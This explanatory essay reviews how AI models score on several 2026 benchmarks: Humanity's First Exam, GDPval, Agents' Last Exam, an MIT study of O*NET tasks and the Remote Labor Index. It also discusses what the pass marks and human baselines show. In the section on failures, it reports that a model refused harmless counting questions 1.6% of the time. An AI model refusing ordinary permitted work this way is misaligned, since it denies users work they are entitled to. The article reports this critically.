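Errors on different steps of a long job can still add up, as Rojas (2026) points out in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*. At 97% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 23 steps without a mistake is just under half. The steps of an ordinary job are probably easier for a model than questions chosen because models had missed them, but they may also involve more actions. On Thinkingbox, a benchmark of business workflows, the Chinese model Kimi K3 succeeded at least once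 in 20 attempts on 94% of tasks but all 20 times on only 18%, according to *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026).

Models are becoming more consistent. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) found that newer models solved the tasks within their reach more often across repeated attempts on every benchmark it studied except one about health. On the exam, Claude Fable's family pass^4 score rose from 49.7% in version 5.1 to 73.7% in version 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra fails fewer than half as many families as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released less than three months before the exam came out.

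### Which questions fail, and whether more reasoning helps

Most of the remaining errors involve pictures. The exam's categories fall into four groups, and the table gives four models' family pass^4 in each group.

| Model | Math and algorithmic | Reasoning and language | Spatial and positional | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 98.3% | 88.9% | 90.1% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5% | 88.9% | 84.0% | 73.9% |
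| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.5% | 83.7% | 73.1% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 83.3% | 83.3% | 74.3% | 62.4% |

The reasoning and language group has only 18 families, so a score of 88.9% there is equivalent to failing two of them. Models differ most in the vision group, which has 51 families.

Across all 18 models, mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In 31% of wrong answers the model misjudged a position, direction or path in an image, and in 23% it miscounted objects. In about 40% of the cases where a model failed a prompt, its answer was off by only one or had only one wrong element. Overlapping objects, such as keys bunched on a ring, were a recurring cause of errors.

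The 73% should be compared with the 58% of prompts that contain an image. The bottom two models produced nearly a third of all failed answers, while GPT-6.2 Astra produced about 1%, so the breakdown of errors mostly describes what smaller models get wrong. Claude Fable 5.2, one of the models under test, assigned the causes, and Gemini 4 Carbon agreed in 84% of cases when it repeated the exercise.

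Other mistakes resembled those people make when they read too quickly. In 8% of wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the familiar version of a puzzle, such as by giving the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition the authors had changed. Small models also made mistakes on procedures in plain text. In 42 such cases, the model worked out the correct result step by step and then wrote down a different one.

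Some failures were refusals rather than wrong answers. Claude Opus 5.5 refused to answer 1.6% of the time, although the questions are harmless, and this lowered its family pass^4 from 67.4% to 63.0%. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, which is reasonable from a user's point of view, but a model's refusal to count mugs doesn't show that it can't count them.

Reasoning for longer before answering helps models a great deal on text tasks but much less on vision tasks. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high increased its family pass^4 from 55.1% to 97.5% on math and algorithmic tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision tasks. A plausible explanation is that a model can check a calculation by working through it again, but more reasoning can't recover a detail it missed in the picture.

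The overall benefit of more reasoning effort varies a lot from model to model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 nearly doubled its score, from 35.3% to 67.6%, while Gemini 4 Neon scored about one point lower, a difference within the margin of error. Even a little reasoning can provide most of the benefit. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 8.0% with no reasoning and 44.7% at high effort, and low effort was enough for 78% of that improvement.

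### How people did on the same questions

DeepMind tested people only on the original question in each family. Four people answered each question, using only pen and paper or a plain notepad. They were right 80.3% of the time on the 315 candidate questions that reached this stage. Kelly and colleagues then dropped every question that fewer than three of the four people had solved, along with any that were ambiguous or otherwise faulty. On the remaining 136 questions, people were right 90.8% of the time, and a typical visual or spatial question took them about a minute.

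Twelve of the 18 models scored above 90.8% on single attempts, even though the test's makers had removed questions that people found hard and kept those that earlier models had got wrong. This is rather surprising for an exam meant to show how models fail at what people find easy, and Kelly and colleagues give it little emphasis.

The comparison between human and model scores isn't exact, because the models' scores cover all 544 prompts and the variants were never tested on people. Originals and variants were about equally difficult for the top twelve models, which suggests that the difference is small overall, but it could still matter in particular families. In one spatial family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, producing 78 wrong answers out of 108, while the other three prompts together had only 11 failures. The researchers had checked that variant by hand for ambiguity,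 but without a human score it is hard to tell whether the models share a weakness or the variant is harder for people too.

There is no human figure for family pass^4 either. If people's mistakes were independent, someone who is right 90.8% of the time would get four different questions right about 68% of the time. Ten models score above 68%, even though they had to answer each of the four prompts four times. This is only a rough comparison, since people differ in how careful they are, but it makes 85.8% weaker evidence of subhuman reliability.

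However, people and models struggled with different questions. People were best at vision questions and worst at math and algorithmic questions, while models showed the opposite pattern. Across 19 categories, the correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always get right. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the easiest categories for people and among the hardest for models.

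Some of the human mistakes were the kind that people share on social media when a model makes them. Three people out of four named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened, and three out of four left out or added a letter when asked to list the capital letters in a sentence.

### How earlier examples of simple failures aged

Collections of simple mistakes tend to go out of date quickly. The best-known example is from 2024, when users discovered that leading chatbots often counted two r's in "strawberry". Language models take in text as chunks that usually contain several letters, so they don't directly receive the spelling of a word. A model that reasons step by step can get around this by writing the word out one letter at a time.

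Humanity's First Exam has no separate score for letter counting. The closest evidence is the math and algorithmic group, which includes reversing and editing strings of letters. GPT-6.2 Astra gets all 16 answers right in 98.3% of the families in that group, and Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon do so in 97.5%. The best current models are therefore unlikely to miscount letters often, although a small model still might.

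SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice text questions, was a more systematic attempt to find problems that are easy for people. It covers space and time, social situations and trick questions. Nine people without specialist knowledge averaged 83.7%, and for a while no model matched them. Claude Fable came close with 81.9%, and with only nine people tested, a two-point lead was weak evidence that people did better. The makers have since struck out the statement that people outperform every tested model, along with the words "Still Surpasses" in the subtitle, "Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models".

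Models seem to have struggled for longer with reading analogue clocks. InternetUA's *Найкращі моделі ШІ провалюють завдання для першокласників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, cites Stanford's AI Index 2026 as finding that models read the time correctly only about half the time. The news report appeared in August, before GPT-6 Astra, so the figure is weak evidence about the newest models. It still fits the pattern in DeepMind's results, since reading a clock face requires seeing which way its two hands point.

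A model may also stop making a famous mistake because developers trained it on that very example. A model that has learned how many r's are in "strawberry" may be no better at other words. DeepMind has tried to prevent this by keeping 432 of its 544 prompts private. It also expects the exam to become outdated. Rojas reports that a contest on Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions, is offering $50,000 worth of prizes until 15 December for everyday questions that current models still get wrong.

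### Do simple errors refute human-level claims?

People who doubt that AGI has arrived often point to mistakes like these. They argue that a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities could do anything an ordinary adult can, including count mugs. By this reasoning, a model that can't count mugs must lack some human ability, even if it has proved many theorems. This argument counts only against the every-task claim and Legg's "Minimal AGI".

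The exam gives the argument some support. GPT-6 Astra, the model behind OpenAI's "AGI era", consistently missed about 2% of the prompts. DeepMind didn't test any eight-year-olds, but Toby Walsh is probably right.

These failures persist when the tester repeats the question, but most disappear when the question changes slightly. Among the top twelve models, in 61% to 85% of the families with any failure, the model failed only one prompt and got the other three right every time. A model that couldn't count at all would fail those three as well. The exam also didn't allow tools, and a model that could enlarge part of an image might well see which mugs are steaming. So the results are better evidence of scattered blind spots than of missing abilities.

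The usual reply to this argument is that people also make systematic errors on simple questions. DeepMind's volunteers did, and nobody would conclude from the treaty question that they lack general intelligence. A standard that disqualifies a system for one silly mistake would also disqualify every human.

This reply answers anyone who treats a screenshot of a single mistake as a refutation. It doesn't defend the every-task claim, which is about how often the system and people succeed at the same kind of task. If people are reliably better than a model at counting objects in a cluttered picture, the claim is false for that model, no matter how badly people do at logic. That seems quite likely for most of the 18 models, but it is an open question for GPT-6.2 Astra, which gets every answer right in 90.2% of the vision families. DeepMind could settle it fairly cheaply by giving the 204 vision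 prompts, including variants, to a larger group of people.

No DeepMind volunteer answered the same question more than once, so the results don't show whether people would repeat their mistakes, as the best models mostly do. Someone who miscounts the mugs may well notice when told to look again. If people usually do, their errors are slips, while the models' errors are more persistent. Asking the volunteers each question several times would help test this.

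For an employer, the difference between the kinds of mistakes people and models make may matter more than how often either makes them. Workplaces have built checks for human mistakes, such as having a second person add up the figures. Few have checks for a model that does the sums perfectly but misjudges which of two boxes an arrow points to. If an insurer used a model to assess storm damage from photographs, the model could do the arithmetic correctly but miscount the damaged roof tiles, and the insurer would pay the wrong amount.

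## GDPval and Agents' Last Exam on office work in dozens of occupations

In April 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.5 did at least as well as experienced professionals in 84.9% of comparisons on GDPval, a benchmark of office work. Two months later, the same model completed only 24.0% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of longer professional jobs. Both benchmarks cover dozens of occupations and take their tasks from people who work in them. They differ in which jobs they include and in what counts as success.

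### How GDPval chose its tasks

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, is named after gross domestic product. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, including manufacturing, health care, finance and government. Within each sector, it selects the mostly digital occupations that earn the most in total wages. GPT-4o classified every task listed for an occupation in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of jobs, as digital or not. An occupation qualified if digital tasks made up at least 60% of its work, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency. The resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year. Choosing by wages fits OpenAI's definition of AGI, which refers to "economically valuable work".

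Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks, at least 30 for each occupation. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the deliverable the professional produced. At least three people reviewed each task, and one of them checked that someone else in the occupation could do it with the information provided.

OpenAI has published 220 of the GDPval tasks, five per occupation, and the main results come from these. Half of them take a professional five hours or less, and the longest takes 100 hours. They cover 208 of the 1,470 O*NET tasks the researchers counted, so they represent only a small part of what these workers do.

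### One task from brief to verdict

TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* mentions a GDPval task that involves auditing price inconsistencies in purchase orders. Suppose a purchasing manager wrote it. The brief might include the orders and supplier quotations, and ask for a spreadsheet listing every order whose price differs from the quotation, with the amount overpaid. The manager also submits a finished spreadsheet. A model gets the brief and files, uses tools such as code and web search, and returns its own spreadsheet. It does this three times, starting from scratch each time.

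Another purchasing expert then opens the brief, the files and the unlabelled spreadsheets, ranks the spreadsheets and explains the ranking in writing. This takes more than an hour on average. Three experts grade each of the model's three attempts, so there are nine verdicts on the task.

If the experts prefer the model's spreadsheet three times, call it a tie twice and prefer the manager's four times, the model's win rate is 33% counting only wins and 56% counting wins and ties. OpenAI usually quotes the figure with ties, so a model reported to match or beat professionals in most comparisons may still lose more often than it wins.

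A win doesn't mean that the audit was correct, either. A spreadsheet that misses one overcharge should beat one that misses two.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

GPT-4o, released about 15 months before the test, won or tied in 13.7% of comparisons, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did best in the original study, with 47.6%. Later models reached about 71% to 74%. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* then reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. SiliconANGLE (2026) called GPT-5.5's result a record when the model came out on 23 April.

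That seems to be the latest published score of this kind. For its next models, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) instead reported GDPval-AA v2, an adaptation by Artificial Analysis that gives each model an Elo rating. Elo ratings come from chess and predict how often one player beats another:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

where *d* is the player's lead in points. GPT-5.6 Sol had 1,748 points and GPT-5.5 had 1,494. The lead of 254 points implies that Sol's work would win about 81% of the time against that of a model which already matched professionals in most comparisons. So 84.9% is probably not the ceiling, but a rating among models doesn't say how often a professional would still win.

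Artificial Analysis (2026) ran its version of GDPval on GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI had reported no GDPval result. Astra scored about 45 points below Sol, which means that Sol's work would beat Astra's about 56% of the time. Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for Sol and 60 for Claude Fable 5.1. It may have stopped too early, in which case the lower score reflects its performance more than its capability.

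### What a win rate is worth to an employer

Patwardhan and colleagues also estimated how much time a professional would save by trying a model first. The professional reads the model's deliverable and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole job from scratch. The expected time is

*M* + *R* + (1 − *w*)*H*

where *M* is the model's working time, *R* the time to review its output, *H* the time the professional needs for the job and *w* the model's win rate. On the public tasks, *H* averaged 404 minutes and *R* 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes and had a win rate of 39%, which gives about 360 minutes. GPT-5 was 90 times faster than the professional, but using it saved only 11% of the professional's time. GPT-4o won so rarely that trying it first made the job take longer.

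If the success rate were 85% and nothing else changed, the total would fall to just under three hours, most of it spent reviewing. The formula omits the harm from a disastrous mistake that the reviewer misses, which in some jobs would outweigh all the time saved.

### File formats and what graders notice

Claude Opus 4.1 did best overall. GPT-5 did best when the deliverable was plain text, and Claude did best on every other type of file, including PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. The experts' written reasons fit this pattern. They praised Claude's layout and GPT-5's accuracy. GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, while Claude lost most often because it had not followed the instructions.

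One explanation is that graders give a lot of weight to appearance. An expert who spends under two hours checking nearly seven hours of work will see a badly laid-out slide at once but could miss a wrong figure deep in a spreadsheet. Differences in occupation or harness could also explain the result. The plain-text tasks come from different occupations than the slide tasks, and the researchers ran Claude through its own app to use its file-creation feature.

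A follow-up experiment with GPT-5 avoids both problems because it used one model on the same kinds of task. The researchers wrote a prompt telling GPT-5 to turn its files into images and look at them before submitting. The share of runs in which it inspected its work rose from 15% to 97%, and the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs disappeared. Its win rate rose by five percentage points, although the prompt didn't add to its knowledge of accounting or nursing. Part of the improvement in GDPval scores over time could therefore come from better-looking files. This isn't necessarily a bias, since clients don't want reports with black squares in them either.

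Agreement between the experts averaged 71%, on a measure that gives 1 when two graders reach the same verdict, 0.5 when only one of them calls a tie and 0 when they reach opposite verdicts. Two graders who picked winners by coin toss would average 50%. Random disagreement mostly averages out over nearly 2,000 verdicts per model, but any preferences the graders share would still affect the results. The grading also wasn't perfectly blind, because style could reveal which model wrote a response. OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok.

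### What a complete brief leaves out

In a GDPval task, the model gets everything it needs in one message and has one chance to answer. Graders judged 89% of the briefs to be about as clear as they would be in real life, partly because GDPval excludes tasks that depend on talking to other people, proprietary software, identifiable personal data or a lot of unwritten knowledge.

In the purchasing example, GDPval tests only the audit itself. Someone has already noticed that prices look wrong, decided that an audit is worthwhile and found the right files. Afterwards, someone has to call the supplier, who may say that a colleague agreed to the new price over the phone.

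Patwardhan and colleagues measured some of the effect by cutting the briefs to 42% of their original length, removing hints about where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out the context. No published result shows whether newer models have the same trouble. The format could also understate what newer models can do. OpenAI says that Astra asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, but a single-message test can't reward good questions.

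### Agents' Last Exam

A group led by Dawn Song at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted longer tasks and a stricter pass mark. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,490 tasks from 55 subfields of 13 industries, excluding physical work. Experts submitted projects that had taken them days or weeks to complete. The designers rejected single operations, such as applying a colour filter to a video. They accepted moving a running cheetah from one video into another, because the editor has to track the animal, cut it out and match the colours.

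The agent works on a virtual computer that holds the input files and the professional software. The expert's result is in a folder that the agent can't see. When the agent stops, a program compares the agent's output with that result. In many tasks the program first checks a basic condition, such as whether a cutting machine could follow the agent's instructions without crashing into anything. If the output fails this check, it scores zero; otherwise, the program measures its accuracy. For images and video, an AI model answers narrow yes-or-no questions and the program adds up the answers.

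Snorkel AI helps fund Agents' Last Exam and publishes scores on a page also titled *Agents' Last Exam*. The page describes a public task in which the agent must calculate the legal fees due on a register of bills under a particular jurisdiction's rules. A program compares the agent's total with a reference total, so the style of the covering note doesn't affect the result.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index, a test built from freelance projects, both rely on human judges. Scoring by program avoids their cost but limits the tasks the exam can include. The designers would accept a request to reproduce an existing game but not one to design a role-playing game with monsters, because no program can check whether the new game is any good. The exam therefore provides little evidence about taste or judgement, which Mollick found to be the remaining weakness in his own tests.

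### Scores on the exam

Each result below is the best from any combination of model and harness, and counts only tasks that earned full credit. The later results are all from Claude Opus 5.5.

| Tier | Tasks | Best in June 2026 | Best later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-Term | 67 | 38.1% | 53.7% |
| Full-Spectrum | 55 | 23.6% | 32.7% |
| Last-Exam | 38 | 2.6% | 15.8% |
| All | 152 | 24.0% | 38.2% |

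A few tasks belong to more than one tier. In June, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex harness had the best overall result, but it passed none of the hardest tasks. Most other combinations of model and harness also passed none, and a few passed one out of 38, which is the 2.6% in the table. Opus 5.5 has since passed six of the 38.

The Last-Exam tier contains the workflows that Sun and colleagues considered hardest, and most agents had failed all of them. A low score there, even a zero, shows that difficult jobs remain, but not how common they are. The Full-Spectrum tier is the better guide to professional work as a whole because it includes at least one task from each of the 55 subfields.

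Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* describes a revised set of 122 public tasks. The most recent leaders on it are GPT-6.2 Astra (47.5%), Claude Fable 5.2 (46.9%) and Qwen 4 (46.7%). Some of the rise in scores comes from the change of tasks, since GPT-6 Astra scored 34.2% on the old set and 42.6% on the new one, and Opus 5.5 went from 38.2% to 43.4%. Costs have fallen faster than scores have risen. GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, passed 25.0% of the old set for an estimated $21 in total, while a similar result from GPT-5.5 had cost about $600.

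Sun and colleagues also found that about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures came from misunderstanding the task or choosing the wrong approach, which they attribute to a lack of specialist knowledge. Agents tended to write a quick script instead of using the software a professional would use. Time was rarely the problem, since only 3.8% of runs reached the five-hour limit.

### Why the two tests disagree

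Four models took both tests in the first half of 2026. The exam scores below are from each model's best harness.

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | Agents' Last Exam, passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 24.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.0% | 20.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 80.3% | 20.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.3% | 15.8% |

The tests put the models in the same order. They disagree only about how close any of them is to doing professional work.

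Task length is one likely reason. Most public GDPval tasks take a professional a day or less, and win rates on GDPval fell steadily as tasks got longer. The tasks in Agents' Last Exam are longer than GDPval's, and a third of its public tasks mainly require specialist graphical software.

The difference in pass marks may matter even more. On GDPval, a model's work needs to be at least as good as one professional's, which may itself have flaws. On Agents' Last Exam, the work must meet every requirement, and the main results include no human baseline. Nobody knows how a second architect or accountant would score if a program checked their work against a colleague's. They would surely do better than 24%, but they might fall well short of 100%, because GDPval's experts often disagreed about what good work looks like. Without a human score, a pass rate of 47.5% shows that agents fail at many professional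 jobs, but not how far they are below human level.

Scoring each test's tasks with the other's method would help separate the two causes. If experts compared the exam's failed deliverables with the originals, without knowing which was which, they might judge some of them to be ties.

### One set of answers, three headlines

A study from MIT shows how much the pass mark can matter when everything else stays the same. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, took 6,648 tasks from O*NET and wrote up to two concrete examples of each, 12,078 in all. Five of 41 language models answered each example in text. People with experience of the job then rated the answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them. A rating of 1 to 3 means that the answer isn't useful, and 4 to 6 that it needs editing. Ratings of 7, 8 and 9 are for work that can be used as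 it is:

| Pass mark | Share of answers that pass |
|---|---|
| At least minimally sufficient (7 or more) | 60.0% |
| At least average-worker quality (8 or more) | 49.7% |
| Better than an average worker (9) | 27.0% |

If these were one system's results, the claim that AI can do most tasks would hold at the lowest pass mark and fail at the middle one by a fraction of a point. A newspaper could accurately report either that AI does most office tasks acceptably or that it beats the average worker at barely a quarter of them.

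The choice of pass mark changes the result far more than the length of the task does. Mertens and colleagues fitted a curve for each pass mark:

share passing = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* + *b* log₁₀ *T*)))

where *T* is the time a person needs, in minutes. For minimally sufficient work, *a* is 1.02 and *b* is −0.27, so the curve gives 63% for a one-hour task and 57% for a ten-hour task. For superior work, *a* is −0.52 and *b* is −0.21, which gives 29% and 25%. Making the task ten times longer costs about six points or fewer, while raising the pass mark costs more than 30.

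These percentages are too low for current systems, because the 41 models include some that were already old and small, and the newest date from 2025. Among leading models, the share of minimally sufficient answers on tasks of about an hour and a half rose from 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% by the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues earlier gave a preliminary estimate of about 65% for tasks of three to four hours. If the trend continues, they expect 88% to 97% of answers to be minimally sufficient by 2030, depending on task length, and 78% to 91% to be superior.

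In another respect, the percentages may be too high. The researchers had GPT-4 select tasks on which a language model could cut the time needed by at least 10%, so the sample left out work that AI can't help with. The raters also had to imagine an average worker's answer for comparison, whereas GDPval's graders compared answers with a real professional's work.

People would also score well below 100% at the top pass mark, which requires superior work, because they can't all be better than average. A score of 27% is therefore not necessarily a poor result. Rating some human answers on the same scale would show what an ordinary workforce scores.

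GDPval's results are just as sensitive. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other experts to review the tasks GPT-5 had lost. The experts rated about 29% of these deliverables as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% rated catastrophic. Most of the rest were acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and in 23% of ratings the expert preferred GPT-5's version. Since GPT-5 lost roughly 60% of its comparisons, only about 18% of all its deliverables were unfit for use, which means about 82% were usable even though its win rate was 39%.

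For a claim of human-level ability, the relevant pass mark is average-worker quality in the MIT study and wins or ties in GDPval. An employer who only wants an acceptable first draft can set a lower one. Only wins would count under OpenAI's charter, but the published 84.9% combines wins and ties.

OpenAI did publish a score of 59.3% for Astra on Agents' Last Exam. This matches Astra's average with partial credit on Snorkel AI's leaderboard, where its pass rate is 34.2%. Partial credit is reasonable for an audit that finds eight of ten overcharges, since someone can recover the money from those eight, but it means much less for a legal bill with the wrong total.

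## The Remote Labor Index and paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents projects that freelancers have already completed, in most cases for paying clients. A project passes only if human evaluators decide that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work, and there is no partial credit. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent had an automation rate of 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. A year later, the best published score was 41.3%, which Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports for the model of that name.

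The index is a joint project of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. They chose freelance projects because each comes with a brief, a price and a finished product, so the agent has to do the whole job.

### How the developers gathered 240 projects

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) started from the 64 categories of work on Upwork, an online marketplace for freelancers. They dropped categories that require physical labour, teamwork or contact with the client, and those whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. They advertised in each of the remaining categories and recruited 358 freelancers, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours through Upwork. The freelancers sold them samples of past work for an average of $41 each.

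This brought in 550 projects. The researchers discarded those that were incomplete or that their web-based viewer couldn't display, and replaced real company names and logos with invented ones. A few dozen projects came from other sources, mostly work that the researchers found online and used with the creators' permission. The final set has 240 projects in 23 categories. Ten are public, and the researchers keep the rest private so that nobody can train a model on them.

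Together the projects cost $143,991 and took more than 6,000 hours, according to the people who did them. The median project cost $200 and took 11.5 hours. The averages are higher, at $633 and 28.9 hours, because a few projects were very large. The most expensive cost $22,500, or nearly 16% of the total. The Remote Labor Index also reports the dollar value of the projects each agent completes, but in that measure the most expensive project counts as much as 112 projects at the median price. A single large project affects the automation rate less because the rate counts every project equally.

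### One project from brief to verdict

In one project, a client wants a freelancer to change the design of an existing engagement ring by replacing the emerald-cut stone in the centre with a marquise cut, which is a pointed oval. The freelancer must deliver an updated 3D model and photorealistic pictures of the ring in rose gold and yellow gold. The input file contains a reference photo and a table of specifications.

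An agent gets the same brief and file, plus a list of the file formats the evaluators can open. At launch, its instructions also told it not to ask questions, whereas a freelancer who was unsure about a measurement could have written to the client.

An evaluator then reads the brief, looks at the freelancer's ring and compares the agent's ring with it. There are three possible ratings:

1. The agent's work doesn't satisfy the brief as well as the freelancer's, or is much worse, and a reasonable client would reject it.
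2. It satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall.

The agent's work passes if at least two of the three evaluators rate it 2 or 3. If the freelancer's work has minor flaws, the evaluators have to forgive similar flaws in the agent's. They may spend up to 20 minutes on a project but should stop as soon as they find a fatal flaw. At launch they took 11.4 minutes on average.

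Scale AI describes an agent failing what appears to be this project at launch. The agent ignored the input file and submitted two AI-generated images of rings that didn't match each other. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 could produce a ring that looked far better, but the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* calls it unprofessional on close inspection because the prongs holding the stone had a crude rounded design. The paper says a client would not accept the ring as finished work. Both attempts count as zero under the index's rule.

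To track this kind of progress, evaluators also compare pairs of agents' deliverables. The Remote Labor Index converts the results into Elo ratings, with the freelancers' work fixed at 1,000. At launch, the best agent's rating was 509.

The researchers first tried giving evaluators a rubric for each project. They found that a deliverable could meet every item and still look amateurish, especially in design work, so they asked for an overall judgement instead. A rubric for the ring could easily have included the right stone and both colours of gold but left out the shape of the prongs.

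Overall judgements are less precise, so it matters whether evaluators agree. They agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgements were reliable. Two people who each accepted a random 2.5% of deliverables would agree about 95% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The researchers got better evidence by rechecking every deliverable that had passed. They also rechecked 50 randomly chosen comparisons and found no case in which an evaluator had wrongly preferred the freelancer's work. With only 50 checks, the true rate of such mistakes could still be as high as 5.8%, more than twice the best score at launch.

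### Why agents failed at launch

Mazeika and colleagues sorted the evaluators' written reasons from about 400 evaluations into four groups. A deliverable could have more than one kind of problem:

| Problem | Share of deliverables |
|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted, empty or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

Some agents drew childlike pictures out of basic shapes. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes, and a house changed from one 3D view to the next. Many of these errors would be obvious to anyone who opened the files, which suggests the agents had not checked their work properly. Mazeika and colleagues make the same point about architecture, games and websites, where checking means looking at the result and trying it out.

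The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and interactive charts. An agent could separate a singer's voice from the accompaniment or design a Halloween advertisement. Scale AI concluded that agents were good at creating something new from a simple prompt and bad at editing existing material to a precise specification.

The harness may have caused some of the failures. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Burnham (2026) point out that the first agents had only one hour per project and that much of the relevant software wasn't installed. Each deliverable cost $2.34 to produce on average, although the budget allowed $30. GPT-5 passed four projects when it used typed commands and two when it operated a screen, but these numbers are too small to rank the two methods.

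### Scores since launch

The other agents at launch scored from 0.8% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 2.1% (Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5). The table lists the best agent at launch and the main results since then. The official leaderboard, Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, gives no confidence intervals, so the last column adds them.

| Model | Published | Automation rate | Projects passed | 95% confidence interval |
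|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | by February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 11.8% to 21.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | by October 2026 | 17.9% | 43 | 13.6% to 23.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | by October 2026 | 20.8% | 50 | 16.2% to 26.4% |
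| Claude Opus 5.5 | by October 2026 | 21.3% | 51 | 16.5% to 26.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 | 35.2% to 47.6% |

The project counts are calculated from the percentages, assuming each is a share of all 240 projects. Scale Labs says it scores models only on the 230 private projects, but 8.33% is 20 out of 240, and no whole number out of 230 gives that figure. The ten public projects therefore seem to be included in the scores. Even if a developer had trained on all ten, this could add at most 4.2 percentage points to its model's score.

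The intervals use Wilson's formula, which works well for small percentages:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *p* is the share of projects passed, *n* is the number of projects and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The formula treats the projects as a random sample of similar work. It doesn't allow for mistakes by evaluators, or for the chance that an agent would do better or worse on a second attempt.

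Import AI (2026) reported the first figure for Fable 5, 16.1%, in early July. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that this figure covered only 218 projects, because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluation was complete. The agent passed 35 of the 218, which gives an interval of 11.8% to 21.5%. If it had failed all 22 missing projects, it would have scored 14.6% (35 of 240), still well ahead of Opus 4.8.

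According to 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese news report, the Center for AI Safety said that the missing projects were spread evenly across fields and levels of difficulty. The later score of 15.8%, or 38 passes out of 240, supports this. If the earlier verdicts stood, Fable 5 passed three of the 22 missing projects (14%), so leaving them out had barely changed the result.

Fable 5 leads Opus 4.8 by 18 projects. If the two agents were equally good, a gap that large would appear only about 1% of the time. On Scale Labs' October leaderboard, Opus 5.5 leads GPT-6 Astra by only one project, which is no evidence that it is better.

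The largest gain came with Fable 5.2, which passed 56 more projects than Fable 5.1. The entire gain from Manus to Fable 5.1 was 37 projects. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, dates the result to 9 November and warns that the 41.3% score is not the share of the world's jobs that AI will eliminate. Anthropic's product page gives the score for "high effort" and refers readers to the model's system card for the method. Because the gain is so large, it is important to know whether the harness and budget also changed.

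These scores count against the most-tasks claim for this kind of work. Astra, the model that Greg Brockman associated with an "AGI era", passed about a fifth of the projects, and the upper end of Fable 5.2's interval is below half. However, like Agents' Last Exam, the index has no score for other professionals given the same briefs. The original freelancers pass by definition, because the index includes only projects that a professional had completed successfully.

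### The July agents and their budgets

By July 2026, the agents had far better tools than at launch. The researchers ran Anthropic's models in Claude Code and OpenAI's in Codex, the companies' own coding tools, and also let the agents take screenshots, click and type. Each agent worked on a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. It had up to 24 hours per project and could use a powerful graphics processor if needed.

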